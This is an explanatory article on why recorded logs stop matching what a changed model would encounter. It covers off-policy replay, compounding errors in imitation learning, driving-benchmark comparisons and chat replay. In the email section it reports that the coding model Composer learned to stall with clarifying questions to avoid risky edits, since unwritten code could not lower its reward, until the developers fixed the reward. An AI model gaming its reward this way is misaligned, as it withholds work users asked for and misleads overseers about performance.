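# Replaying recorded experience to a changed model: how learning makes the record stop matching what would have happened

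## What a log contains and which part depends on the model

In machine learning, replay means giving a model stored experience in place of new experience. Software records what a program receives and does, and engineers later feed the recording back to the program, or to a newer version of it, to test or train it. *Model-Based and Model-Free Replay Mechanisms for Reinforcement Learning in Neurorobotics*, a paper on robot learning, traces the practice to the 1990s and Long-Ji Lin of Carnegie Mellon University. Lin worked on reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn from rewards which actions to take. An agent with replay stores each step (the situation, the action, the new situation and the reward) and goes over them again between periods of acting.

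Learning changes a model's behaviour, but a recording shows how the world responded to the old behaviour. If the model would now act differently at some point in the recording, replaying the rest gives it responses to actions it would not have taken. How much this matters depends on which parts of the recording resulted from the model's own actions.

### Acting, recording, learning, acting again

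A model acts under a policy, which is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to choose an action given what it has seen so far. Software writes the inputs, the actions and any rewards to a log. The model then enters an offline phase, in which it learns from stored data without acting in the world. Afterward it acts again with the altered policy. The earlier model is the version whose actions produced the log, and the changed model is the version after learning.

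Some companies run this cycle several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a loop of about five hours at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with its coding model Composer, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a slower cycle, in which an assistant works by day and trains overnight on lessons drawn from the day's conversations. It also notes that most assistants on the market keep their weights frozen for each user and rely on notes and summaries instead.

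Changes to a model's notes can change its policy too. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in language model agents to include updates from experience to the model's weights, its stored memories and skills, or both. For replay, it hardly matters where an update is stored, because whatever persists through the offline phase and alters later choices is part of the policy. Adaptation within a day doesn't change the policy, since the policy takes the whole history (all inputs and actions so far) as its input. A model that reads "keep it short" at nine and writes short messages at ten is still following the same policy. The distinction is less clear in designs such as that of *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), where some consolidation into the network happens during the waking phase, so one day's log mixes records from several slightly different earlier models.

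Engineers use logs to test a changed model, train it further and rehearse its old skills. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that keeps the beginning of a real conversation and lets an unreleased model write the next response. OpenAI reports that it analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations in this work. The system in *CLaaS* (2026) trains an agent further on rollouts (sequences the agent produced by acting) collected during deployment, because a realistic offline copy of a complex environment takes too many resources to build. Neural networks quickly forget what they learned before when they train on something new, and *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) uses replay to protect against this.

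### One day of email

Suppose an assistant handles one person's mail. At eight on Tuesday, a weather service sends its forecast. At nine, the user asks the assistant to tell a client that they can meet on Thursday. The assistant emails the client at once and proposes ten o'clock, a time it guessed. At half past nine, the client replies that ten is impossible but three would work. At ten, the landlord writes about repairs to the lift. At eleven, having read the exchange, the user complains that the assistant should have asked about the time.

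Overnight the assistant learns to send clarifying questions. On Wednesday an engineer replays Tuesday's log to the changed model. After the nine o'clock request, this model would send the user the question "What time on Thursday?" The log contains no answer because the assistant didn't send that question on Tuesday. The next entry in the log is the client's reply to an email that the changed model would not have sent.

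Such changes do happen. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because code it did not write could not lower its reward. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and corrected the reward. Without that correction, older logs would have contained many user reactions to edits that the newer model no longer made. Dennis and colleagues use overnight training to try to produce a similar effect deliberately. After a model has made a mistake, found it and fixed it, they want it to take the right approach the first time on the next occasion. The recorded error message then belongs to code that the changed model would not write. In their tests, a small model answered 9.1% of questions about such lessons before the training and 74.6% after it, without access to the conversations in either case. This shows that offline training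 can change a model substantially, but the figures do not measure the share of actions that would differ in a working day, because another model generated the conversations and the questions test knowledge more than conduct.

### Two factors

The example has a simple mathematical form. Let xₜ be the input at step t and aₜ the action that follows it, and let hₜ be the history up to and including xₜ. The probability of the whole log is then

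P(log) = ∏ₜ W(xₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) · π(aₜ | hₜ)

where the sign ∏ₜ means that one multiplies over all steps. W is the probability of the world's response, given the history and the last action. "World" covers everything outside the model: the client, the user, the weather service, any software tool. π is the policy, the probability of the model's choice given the history. At the first step there is no earlier action, and W is just the probability of the first input.

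The product follows from the chain rule of probability, so it doesn't require the steps to be independent. Under the chain rule, the probability of a sequence is the product of each item's probability given all the items before it. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the same product for the case where the current state contains everything relevant from the past. An exchange of emails needs the longer history, and *When to Intervene?* (2026) uses it too, describing a language model agent as drawing its next action from a policy given the goal and the full trace so far.

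Learning replaces π with a new policy π′ and doesn't change W. Suppose that, given a request like the one at nine o'clock, the earlier model sent an email without asking 95% of the time and asked first 5% of the time, while the changed model sends 10% of the time and asks 90%. The factor for the assistant's choice on Tuesday falls from 0.95 to 0.10. The factor for the client's reply, given that the email was sent, stays the same, because a client who gets an email proposing ten o'clock on Thursday still can't come at ten. So the entry is still a true record of what followed that action in that history. But the sequence as a whole is no longer a sample of what the changed model would encounter, because far fewer of its days would start with a guess and a correction.

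In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) took the same approach to Bing's advertising system. They treated a new model for scoring advertisements as replacing one factor in a long product of probabilities, with every other factor unchanged. Dividing the new product by the old one cancels the unchanged factors, and methods that reweight a log depend on this cancellation.

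This assumes that W depends on the model only through its actions and that the log is long enough to contain the actions that matter, which may not hold. An engineer who cuts a log into days and treats the days as independent assumes that the model's behaviour on Monday has no effect on Tuesday's requests. Bottou and colleagues call this an isolation assumption. They write that it is true only up to a point, because the advertisements on one page affect whether the user comes back, and they recommend tracking extra measures of user satisfaction to see how well it holds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly notes that when software assigns coding tasks to models, a live policy can change the kinds of tasks that people submit later. If the email assistant asks sensible questions for a month, its user might start to hand over more delicate mail.

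Some software checks that each log entry still applies before reusing it. The debugging tool in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which replays runs of several cooperating agents, returns a recorded result only if the new call matches the recorded one, and otherwise ends the replay. On Tuesday's log, a tool of this kind would stop just after nine.

### The same log, on-policy and off-policy

On Tuesday evening the log is on-policy data for the assistant, meaning that the model being trained or tested produced it. By Wednesday morning the same file is off-policy data, because it came from a different version of the model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how quickly this happens with a model that suggests code edits. Cursor's learning rule needs actions drawn from the policy it is improving. After a single update, Cursor has only samples from the previous policy, so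 it must release the new version to users and collect data again, which took one and a half to two hours at the time.

Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the data and those the model will meet. With the invented percentages above, a log of 200 vague requests contains about ten in which the user answers a question from the assistant, while the changed model would face about 180 such answers. Most machine learning tools assume there is no distribution shift. Levine and colleagues point out that standard supervised learning (training on examples with known right answers) aims at good performance on data like the training data, whereas the purpose of learning from a log is usually to do something other than what the log shows.

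Coverage is the extent to which a log contains the situations and actions that the changed model would produce. Ten answered questions give little coverage of 180. If the earlier model had never asked, the log would give no coverage, and another year of that model's logs would add none. Bottou and colleagues distinguish these two shortages when they estimate how a changed system would have performed. Collecting more data in the same way can fix a small sample, but if the old policy rarely visited the conditions in question, the collection method has to change.

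### Inputs that would have come anyway

Parts of Tuesday would have reached the assistant whatever it did.

| Tuesday's input | Does it depend on what the assistant did that day? |
|---|---|
| Weather forecast, eight o'clock | No |
| User's request, nine o'clock | No, it came before the changed action |
| Client's reply, half past nine | Yes, without the email there is no reply |
| Landlord's message, ten o'clock | No |
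| User's complaint, eleven o'clock | Yes, it concerns the email |

In *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022) call inputs exogenous if they evolve independently of the model's actions, and call whatever those actions affect endogenous. Their main example is a cloud operator who assigns virtual machines to physical servers. To a first approximation, where the operator places one machine doesn't affect which requests come next. The operator also knows how a placement uses up a server's capacity, so they can run any policy on last month's requests and compute how it would have done. Sinclair and colleagues write that such a dataset "can be safely replayed", and coverage is no longer a problem.

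Both facts are needed. The email assistant has a few exogenous inputs but no known formula for how clients respond to emails. An engineer can also easily assume an input is exogenous when it is not. *CausalSim* (2022), on the simulation of computer systems, uses the term "exogenous trace assumption" for the belief that a new algorithm would leave the recorded trace unchanged, and warns that results are biased where it is false. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a trace that looks easy because the policy in use at the time sent the hard work elsewhere.

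Even the clear cases in the table need some care. The forecast doesn't depend on the assistant because the weather service sends it automatically. If the assistant had fetched it with a tool, the weather would still be independent of the assistant, but the forecast would be in the log only because the assistant had looked it up. The landlord's message would say the same thing whatever the assistant did on Tuesday. But in the log it arrives after an exchange with the client, whereas the changed model might receive it while still waiting for the user to answer a question. Since a policy responds to the whole history, the same message may then lead to a different action.

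### Why an image classifier escapes

This problem does not arise when someone tests a new image classifier on old photographs, because the label it gives one picture does not affect which picture comes next. In the formula, W(xₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) reduces to W(xₜ). A system whose actions do not affect its next inputs runs in open loop. The email assistant normally runs in closed loop, because its actions do affect its next inputs, but replay makes it run in open loop until the recording ends.

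It also helps that someone has labelled each picture with the right answer, because one can then score any output from the classifier, including one that no earlier classifier gave. Bottou and colleagues state the general condition that, to replay data in this way, one must know every step that leads from the changed component to the measured result. For a classifier, those steps are the classifier itself and the scoring rule.

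An advertising log fails this test even if it is only one step long, because it records whether the user clicked on the advertisement shown but not whether they would have clicked on the others. *Constructing Effective Personalized Policies Using Counterfactual Inference from Biased Data Sets* (2016) describes data of this kind, which contain the features of the case, the action taken and the reward for that action alone. A classifier is no longer an exception once its outputs affect the world. If its labels decide where a camera points next, the old photographs depend on the old model's labels, so they have the same defect as Tuesday's log.

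### A changed model and a changed world

A log can also go stale for reasons unrelated to learning. Suppose the client leaves the firm on Tuesday night and a successor who is free at ten takes over. If the earlier model sent the same email again on Wednesday, it would get a different reply because W has changed, even though π has not.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a separate kind of replay for each of the two changes. Mock replay gives recorded tool outputs to a new model and compares the conclusions step by step, so only the model changes. Live replay carries out the original plan on the current systems, which keeps the actions fixed while the world varies. As the email example suggests, mock replay is limited because a new model that would have called a different tool still receives the output of the old call.

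The two kinds of staleness need different fixes. OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that people's use of AI has changed a good deal in a few years, so older public conversations may not bring out the failures that occur today, or not at the same rates. Newer conversations help with that, but they don't correct for a change in the model if an earlier version took part in them. Even a log recorded ten minutes ago can contain replies to emails that the current model would never send.

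### Two questions in "what would have happened"

Someone who asks what would have happened if the assistant had asked first may want to know how such days go on average under the new policy, or how that Tuesday would have gone with that client and that user. The second question is about a counterfactual in the strict sense, meaning what would have happened on that particular occasion had the assistant acted differently. Bottou and colleagues also use the word for averages, and they remark that averages avoid the conceptual difficulties of single cases and can be measured with a randomised experiment. For example, one could have the assistant ask first on a random half of all vague requests and compare the results with the other half. An experiment can't show how that Tuesday would have gone, because the day can't be repeated.

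The answers can conflict, as a small example from Sinclair and colleagues shows. A sailor picks one of two routes before knowing the wind. In an east wind (probability 0.49), the first route takes 100 units of time and the second takes 1. In a west wind (probability 0.51), they take 50 and 51. The first route averages 0.49 × 100 + 0.51 × 50 = 74.5 and the second 26.5, so a sailor who cannot foresee the wind should always take the second. Yet the west wind blows on more than half of all days, and on those days this policy gives a slightly slower trip than the first route would have.

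The sailor's log is enough to answer both questions, because the wind does not depend on the route and the table gives the duration of either route in either wind. Tuesday's log contains less information, so to estimate the average, one might use logs from other days on which the assistant did ask. For Tuesday itself, one has to infer what this user would have answered. The later entries can help with that, even though they are useless as inputs to the changed model. For example, if the user's complaint at eleven mentions that the meeting was always meant for the afternoon, one can guess the answer. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) makes this kind of inference systematic by using structural causal models to infer the hidden circumstances of an occasion from its record and then rerun the occasion with a different action.

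## How one changed action invalidates the inputs after it

In Wednesday's replay, the changed model asks the user a question at the point where the log shows an email to the client. Both models have had the same history, hₜ, but the changed model chooses a′ₜ where the earlier one chose aₜ. In real use, the next input would come from W(· | hₜ, a′ₜ) instead of W(· | hₜ, aₜ), so it would be the user's answer. The changed model would then choose its next action given a history that contains a different action and a different input.

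That next action may differ from the logged one for a reason unrelated to what the model learned overnight. If the landlord's message arrives while the assistant is still waiting for the user's answer, the assistant might hold the message back to avoid interrupting twice. The earlier model would have done the same in that situation. So after the first difference, both the new policy and the new history can make actions differ from the log, and each difference changes the inputs again.

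When the changed model's action first differs from the logged one, replay software can stop or continue in one of two ways. It can replace the changed model's action with the logged one in the history. Each later step then tests what the changed model would do in the earlier model's position. This is a reasonable test of single choices, but together the steps do not show the day the changed model would have had. The software can instead keep the changed model's question in the history and append the client's logged reply, but then the client turns down a proposal that is not in the history.

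### How long a log lasts

Many differences have no consequences. If the changed model signs off with "Best wishes" where the earlier one wrote "Kind regards", the client will reply in the same way. Let e be the probability that, at a step where the log still applies, the changed model does something different enough to alter what comes next. If e is the same at every step, the log still applies after T steps with probability

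(1 − e)ᵀ

If e is the probability that the model makes a consequential change at any given step, about 36% of 50-step logs still apply at the end when e = 0.02, and about 8% when e = 0.05. Half of all logs have stopped applying after 34 steps at the lower rate and after 14 at the higher rate. For 90% of 50-step logs to apply to the end, the model must make a consequential change at no more than about one step in 500.

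The formula assumes that differences occur at random across steps, but in practice they may cluster. Suppose 1,000 logs of 50 steps each contain 1,000 consequential differences, a rate of 2% per step. If the differences fall at random, about 640 of the logs contain at least one. If the changed model behaves differently only when a request is vague, and vague requests occur in 100 of the logs, the other 900 are intact. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to how many logs are usable unless one also knows where the differences occur.

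Another difficulty is that a plain count of mismatches overstates e when a model chooses at random. The earlier email assistant asked first 5% of the time. If it were run again on its own log, it would pick a different action from the one logged in 9.5% of cases (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), even though its policy had not changed and the log was still a fair sample of its behaviour. A better measure is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move to turn one policy's choices into the other's. This is zero between the earlier model and itself, and 0.85 between the earlier model and the changed one, which asks first 90% of the time.

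### From a small error rate to a large cost

How much harm a departure does is separate from how soon it comes. Researchers first worked out the harm for imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that people usually treated this as ordinary supervised learning, even though the learned policy affects the inputs it will later have to handle. They showed that errors can then compound, and that their bound on how much worse the policy performs than the expert grows with the square of the task's length.

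The derivation is short. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, so that a run of T steps costs at most T. Let e be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert in a situation that the expert encounters. Now imagine both of them starting from the same point and having the same luck. As long as they choose the same actions, they meet the same situations and pay the same costs. The probability that they first part at step t is at most e, because until then the learner has met only situations from the expert's run. After they part, the learner may be somewhere the demonstrations never went, so one assumes the worst, which is that it pays the full cost at all T − t + 1 remaining steps while the expert would have paid nothing. Adding this up over all steps gives

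extra cost ≤ e·T + e·(T − 1) + … + e·1 = e·T(T + 1)/2

If e is only an average, all the errors might fall near the start, where each can spoil almost the whole run, so the bound is e·T².

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) connect a version of the bound to the survival calculation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. The first error comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹, since the learner must have got through the previous t − 1 steps without one. At e = 0.001, the expected number of steps at or after the first error is about 1.25 in a run of 50 and about 4.9 in a run of 100, so doubling the length almost quadruples it. This growth can't continue forever, because the loss over T steps can't exceed T. At e = 0.02 and T = 50, e·T² is already 50, the maximum possible loss, so the bound gives no information. Rajaraman and colleagues also note that the quadratic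 bound holds for random policies if e is the total variation distance.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example, taken from earlier work by Kääriäinen, in which quadratic growth occurs. Its formula fits a program that has to keep repeating the last symbol of a two-symbol alphabet and switches to the wrong one with probability e. With e = 0.02 and 50 steps, a program that receives the correct previous symbol each time makes one mistake on average, so an open-loop test would measure its accuracy as 98%. If it receives its own previous output instead, it copies each mistake until a second slip undoes it. It then makes about 14.6 mistakes on average, and a closed-loop test would measure its accuracy as about 71%.

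For replay, the earlier model takes the expert's place and the changed model takes the learner's. An imitator is supposed to match the expert, whereas engineers hope the changed model will do better than the earlier one. The side-by-side argument works in both directions, so e·T² limits how much lower, as well as how much higher, the changed model's average cost could be than the average cost in the log. An engineer can estimate e from the log alone by giving the changed model each logged history and comparing its choice with the earlier model's.

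### When the growth is only linear

A wrong turn on a motorway may delay a driver by half an hour, while a slight drift within a lane causes no delay if the driver steers back. Ross and colleagues account for this difference with u, the most that one different action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. They prove that the extra cost is at most u·T·e. If the email assistant's wrong guess about a time always takes three steps to sort out, u is 3, and a 50-step day with e = 0.02 has an expected extra cost of at most 3, compared with 50 under the quadratic bound. If a single mistake can ruin everything after it, u is about as large as T, and the bound again grows quadratically with T.

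But in this result, e is instead the rate at which the learner departs from the expert in the situations that *the learner* reaches, and a log of the expert's behaviour doesn't contain those. Even if an expert driver could easily recover from a drift, a program trained without examples of drifting may make it worse. This is why interactive methods such as DAgger ask the expert to label situations from the learner's runs. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) still gives the same reason for preferring interaction to recorded demonstrations. So an engineer with only a log can verify the quadratic bound but usually has to assume that the linear one applies.

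Recovery also allows a log to become useful again. Suppose a run that matches the log has probability e of leaving it at each step, and a run that has left it has probability r of returning to a situation like the recorded one. Over a long run, the log applies at a fraction r/(r + e) of the steps. With e = 0.02 and r = 0.2, this fraction stays near 91% as the run gets longer, whereas without recovery the log would rarely still apply after 200 steps. But the log applies again only if everything that affects later inputs matches the recording. A car that gets back into its lane two seconds late meets traffic in different positions. If an assistant reads its whole history, the extra question is still there, so the later log entries are valid only to the extent that neither the assistant nor the people it writes to still react to that question.

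The quadratic term also depends on how one measures loss, because loss can normally add up over more steps in a longer run. If all that matters is whether the meeting takes place, the loss for a whole run is either 0 or 1. The extra loss then can't exceed the probability of any consequential difference, which is at most T·e, so it grows at most linearly even if no mistake can be repaired.

Rajaraman and colleagues also qualify the 2010 result. Ross and Bagnell had illustrated the quadratic growth with a problem in which the learner errs at a fixed rate, but Rajaraman and colleagues observe that a learner that copies a single demonstration makes no errors in that problem. They therefore asked what a learner can achieve with N demonstrations in a world with S possible situations. In the worst case, the learner's expected shortfall relative to the expert is of the order S·T²/N, and no method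 improves on this without further assumptions, even if the learner can question the expert during its own runs. This doesn't contradict the linear result, because recovery is impossible in their worst case. They reduce the growth from T² to T^1.5 when the learner knows how the world responds to actions and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation.

The part of this that helps replay is knowledge of W, the world's factor in the product for the log, but a log gives W only for the actions the earlier model took. Unlike an imitator, which gets closer to its expert with more demonstrations, the changed model doesn't get closer to the earlier one with more logs, because its training was meant to move it away.

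### Four ways to test a driving program on a recording

Self-driving research is the best place to see these effects measured, because engineers have run both open-loop and closed-loop tests on many of the same programs. These programs, called planners, use camera images and other data to choose the car's path. The log usually comes from a human driver, so the logged policy may differ more from the tested one than two versions of one model would from each other. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the failure that Ross and Bagnell's theory predicts. A planner that strays from the expert's behaviour may enter situations that are rare in its training data, and its errors then compound until it leaves the route or collides with something.

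*DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares test set-ups by what controls the other traffic and where the camera images come from. In the traditional open-loop test, both the traffic and the images come from the log. In a typical closed-loop test, a simulator draws the images and software steers the other cars. The paper's own benchmark, also called DriveE2E, uses new images but recorded traffic. Another benchmark, NAVSIM, simulates the car's planned motion for four seconds without new images. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, a fully simulated benchmark in which the other traffic reacts.

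| Set-up | Images | The tested car | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully recorded inputs | Recorded | Stays on the recorded path, whatever the planner proposes | Recorded |
| Simulated motion with recorded traffic (NAVSIM) | Recorded, up to the moment of planning | Follows the planner's path for four seconds | Recorded |
| New camera views with recorded traffic (DriveE2E) | Drawn from the car's new position | Goes where the planner steers it | Recorded |
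| Traffic that reacts (Bench2Drive) | Drawn from the car's new position | Goes where the planner steers it | Responds to the tested car |

When all the inputs are recorded, a planner's mistakes don't affect its later inputs. If it proposes to drift to the left, the next image still shows the road from where the human driver was. The usual score is the average distance in metres between the planner's proposed path and the human's. In DriveE2E, a planner that drifts gets images from its new position, but the cars around it still move as they did in the recording.

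The recorded traffic also depends on the original car's path, because the car's cameras don't record vehicles hidden behind a bus, and a planner that takes a different line might have to deal with them. Yu and colleagues avoid most of this gap by taking their traffic from cameras mounted high above 15 intersections in Beijing. To measure the gap's effect, they deleted all road users that the original car could not have seen and tested four planners again. The planner VAD's driving score rose from 62.3 to 65.9, and UniAD's rose from 77.6 to 78.5. One weaker planner scored slightly lower. The changes are small, but they suggest that a log from a single vehicle can make traffic look a little easier than it was.

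### A recorded car cannot brake

Suppose the human driver crossed an intersection at 40 kilometres an hour with another car ten metres behind. The planner under test slows to 25. A real driver in the car behind would brake, but the recorded car keeps to its old positions at its old times and hits the back of the test vehicle. Like the client's reply in the email example, the recorded car's motion follows from an action that was not taken in the replay.

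Yu and colleagues show three of VAD's failures in DriveE2E that fit this pattern. In one, VAD's car accelerates too slowly while going straight, and a trailing vehicle hits it. In another, it is too cautious while competing for a lane and collides with a car coming from behind on the right. In the third, it is too cautious in a left turn and collides with oncoming traffic. Yu and colleagues attribute the collisions to the planner's slowness, which may be right, since hesitating in an intersection is dangerous. But under their rules the other vehicles could not react, so the pictures don't show which of these collisions would have happened with real drivers.

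Recorded traffic can also make bad driving look safe. Wang and colleagues describe a planner that cuts in narrowly ahead of another car. In the recording that car drives on undisturbed, but a real driver might brake hard or swerve and cause a new hazard. They also argue that recorded traffic favors timid planners, which seems to conflict with VAD's collisions. The scoring rules and the length of the test may explain the difference. NAVSIM counts only collisions for which the tested car is at fault and ends after four seconds, so a slow car may lose few points. In DriveE2E, a slow car drives the whole scene while the recorded traffic closes in on it. The direction of the error therefore depends on the test, so adding or subtracting a constant can't correct it.

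Yu and colleagues give practical reasons for still using recorded traffic. Their scenes contain many road users, and simulating a reaction for each would make large tests impractical. They also consider current models of reactive traffic immature, because these can behave erratically at busy intersections and there is no firm standard for realism. A simulated driver is itself a guess about W, and the guess affects results. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Hagedorn and colleagues replaced the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple and widely used formula for how a car follows the one in front, with traffic that had learned to react. The planners' scores fell by different amounts, and their ranking changed.

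### Whether a recorded test predicts real driving

The theoretical problems matter more because open-loop tests can rank planners in a different order from closed-loop tests. On DriveE2E, the two tests agreed on the worst planner but not on the order of the better ones. A planner that uses only the car's own past motion did worst on both, with an average distance of 8.36 metres from the recorded path and success in 1% of scenes. Three stronger planners stayed much closer to the path, with average distances of 0.89 metres for VAD, 0.98 for MomAD and 1.08 for UniAD. Yet UniAD, the furthest of the three from the path, completed the most scenes at 47%, compared with 35% for VAD and about 30% for MomAD.

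In May 2026, Wang and colleagues looked for the same relationship across two benchmarks, using published results from other groups' tests of planners rather than running new tests. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the planners in the same order, −1 when the orders are reversed and near 0 when they are unrelated. Their closed-loop measure was the driving score on simulated routes with reactive traffic. This score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction.

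The paper's reported correlation between distance from the recorded path and driving score was −0.36 across seven planners. Smaller distances are better, so the correlation would be close to −1 if distance predicted driving score well. UniAD had the smallest distance (0.73 metres) but the second-worst driving score. The seven pairs of numbers printed in the paper give a correlation of about −0.14 instead. Neither value shows a reliable relationship, but seven planners are too few to rule one out.

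NAVSIM's own score did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score across eight planners. It starts from whether the planned path avoids collisions and stays on the drivable area, and combines this with the time left before a possible collision, progress along the route and comfort. NAVSIM's traffic is recorded too, so the result suggests that the choice of measure matters a great deal even when the other cars cannot react. Distance from the recorded path penalises a planner for every difference, while the NAVSIM score comes closer to penalising only the differences that have consequences.

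Some planners still ranked differently on the two benchmarks. SafeDrive came third of eight on NAVSIM, with the best marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but only fifth on Bench2Drive. DriveSuprim was first on NAVSIM and second on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's lower rank on Bench2Drive to its caution, since closed-loop tests penalize slow driving. Their data support this explanation only weakly. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the planners that overtook it on Bench2Drive. By their description, they also scored these eight planners under rules that report slow driving separately from the driving score.

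They also suggest a "snowball effect" that resembles Ross and Bagnell's compounding errors. A planner that is slightly slow for four seconds loses about 2% of its progress score on NAVSIM. Over a route of several minutes, the same slowness could make it miss a green light, wait out the red and eventually run out of time. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

The figures −0.36 and 0.90 come from mostly different planners and from different versions of the driving score, so the contrast between them doesn't isolate the effect of the open-loop measure. With eight planners, a correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98, by the usual approximation. The planners also differ in their cameras, network designs and training data, and the same planner's driving score can vary by about five points between runs. The benchmarks differ in more than whether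 the traffic reacts. NAVSIM tests a single four-second plan in scenes recorded on real roads, while Bench2Drive tests whole routes in artificial scenes and requires the planner's path to be converted into steering and braking. Any of these differences could have moved SafeDrive from third to fifth place.

When an engineer replays a log to a new version of the same model, most of these differences between planners disappear. Wang and colleagues cite results from a team at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. As the team gave planners of a single design more data and computing power, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together along a regular curve, though the pattern did not hold between designs. Yu and colleagues found less agreement when they tested a single design, UniAD, at several points during its training. Its distance from the recorded path followed a different trend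 from its success rate, although the changes in distance were very small. Its open-loop collision rate did follow the closed-loop results, but fluctuated more. The Waymo curve also describes planners that grew by getting more data and computing power, so it is little evidence about a model whose developers have deliberately taught it a new behavior.

### Scores that do not refer to the old path

Hajieghrary and colleagues propose separating two kinds of measure that benchmarks often add together. They call a measure log-coupled if replacing the recorded path with another can change the result while the tested car's driving stays the same. One example is whether the car stays within 2.4 metres of where the human drove. A log-independent measure depends only on what happened in the test, such as whether the car hit anything or ran a red light. In their example, two planners drive on an empty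 two-lane road. One follows the human's path in the first lane, and the other makes exactly the same movements in the second. Both drive equally well, but only the first gets full marks on the log-coupled measure. An exact replay of the human's path also gets full marks on that measure, even if the human drove badly.

They tested a planner of their own design on 150 recorded scenarios, with traffic that reacted according to the Intelligent Driver Model. The planner scored on average 0.04 percentage points below a replay of the human drivers on 16 log-independent rules about safety and traffic law, but 10.1 points below it on the two log-coupled rules. Two simpler planners scored almost the same on the log-independent rules (91.8% and 91.5%) but very differently on the log-coupled ones (33.0% and 67.9%). Averaging all the rules would have made planners that obeyed the safety and traffic rules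 about equally well appear considerably different in quality.

Hajieghrary and colleagues work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, and judged their own planner by their own rules. The average of −0.04 also includes some real failures. Compared with the human drivers, the planner lost 2.9 points for driving onto surfaces it should have avoided, 2.3 for speeding and 2.1 for leaving the drivable area, but offset these losses with gains such as keeping a better distance from the car ahead. The three losses occurred almost entirely in scenarios where the planner strayed furthest from the human's path, and disappeared in the half where it stayed closer. So distance from the recorded path is a poor measure of driving quality, but a large distance may still help identify scenarios to check for failures.

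Separating the measures also doesn't correct the inputs. A collision is log-independent under their definition because it depends only on where the vehicles were during the test. In their tests, the other vehicles could react. If an engineer applied the same collision rule on DriveE2E, the score would no longer refer to the human's path, but the car approaching from behind would still drive as if the human were in front of it.

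## Replaying conversations and tool calls to a new language model

Recorded conversations with a chat model go stale in the same way as recorded email and traffic. Engineers can reuse them in three ways, which differ in how many of the recorded messages still make sense.

### One dialogue, three procedures

Suppose a user asks the earlier version of a chat model what to cook for six people on Saturday, and it suggests mushroom risotto. The user mentions that one guest can't eat dairy and asks whether to leave out the butter. The model recommends olive oil instead. The user then asks, "Can I make it the day before?", and the model advises against it because risotto turns stodgy overnight. Given the same opening question, the changed model suggests a lentil curry with coconut milk.

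The first procedure feeds all the recorded user messages to the changed model in order and lets it write every reply. After proposing the curry, the model receives the question about butter, much as the email assistant received an answer to a proposal it had not made. It may point out that the curry contains no butter, or it may discuss some other dish as if it had proposed it, but neither reply shows how it would respond to a user who had read about the curry. The problem is harder to notice with the last message, "Can I make it the day before?", because the question makes sense after either dish. The right answer for a curry is yes, which differs from the recorded answer, so a grader who compares the two would mark the new one wrong.

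The second procedure keeps the recorded conversation up to some user message, discards the rest, and has the changed model write only the next reply. If the engineer cuts after the question about butter, the history still contains the risotto, so the question makes sense. In the product for the log, the engineer keeps hₜ as recorded, replaces π(aₜ | hₜ) with π′(aₜ | hₜ), and stops before the world responds. The new action can't conflict with later recorded inputs because the procedure doesn't use them.

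But the probability of hₜ still depends on all the earlier model's previous choices. A model that recommends curry will rarely have to discuss the butter in a risotto. If it handles that discussion badly, the test gives too much weight to a weakness that few of its users would notice. The test also includes none of the questions that a curry would prompt. Only the opening message avoids this problem, because no reply comes before it.

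In the third procedure, the changed model has a new conversation with a live person, or with a simulated user such as those that *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds from recorded coding sessions. The user therefore always responds to what the changed model wrote. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) calls this closed-loop arrangement interactive evaluation, and calls open-loop arrangements, such as the first two procedures, static. The static procedures are much cheaper, so it matters how far their results differ from those of live conversation.

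### Recorded histories against live conversation

The first large comparison, *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021), predates today's chat models. It studied systems that answer a person's questions about a passage the person can't see. The systems either copy an answer from the passage or reply that they cannot answer. The usual test gave a system each recorded question with the earlier questions and a human's answers to them. This is the second procedure applied at every turn, with a human in place of the earlier model. Li and colleagues had crowd workers hold 1,446 live conversations with four systems and judge the answers. They also ran the first procedure, in which each system received the recorded questions with its own earlier answers instead of the human's.

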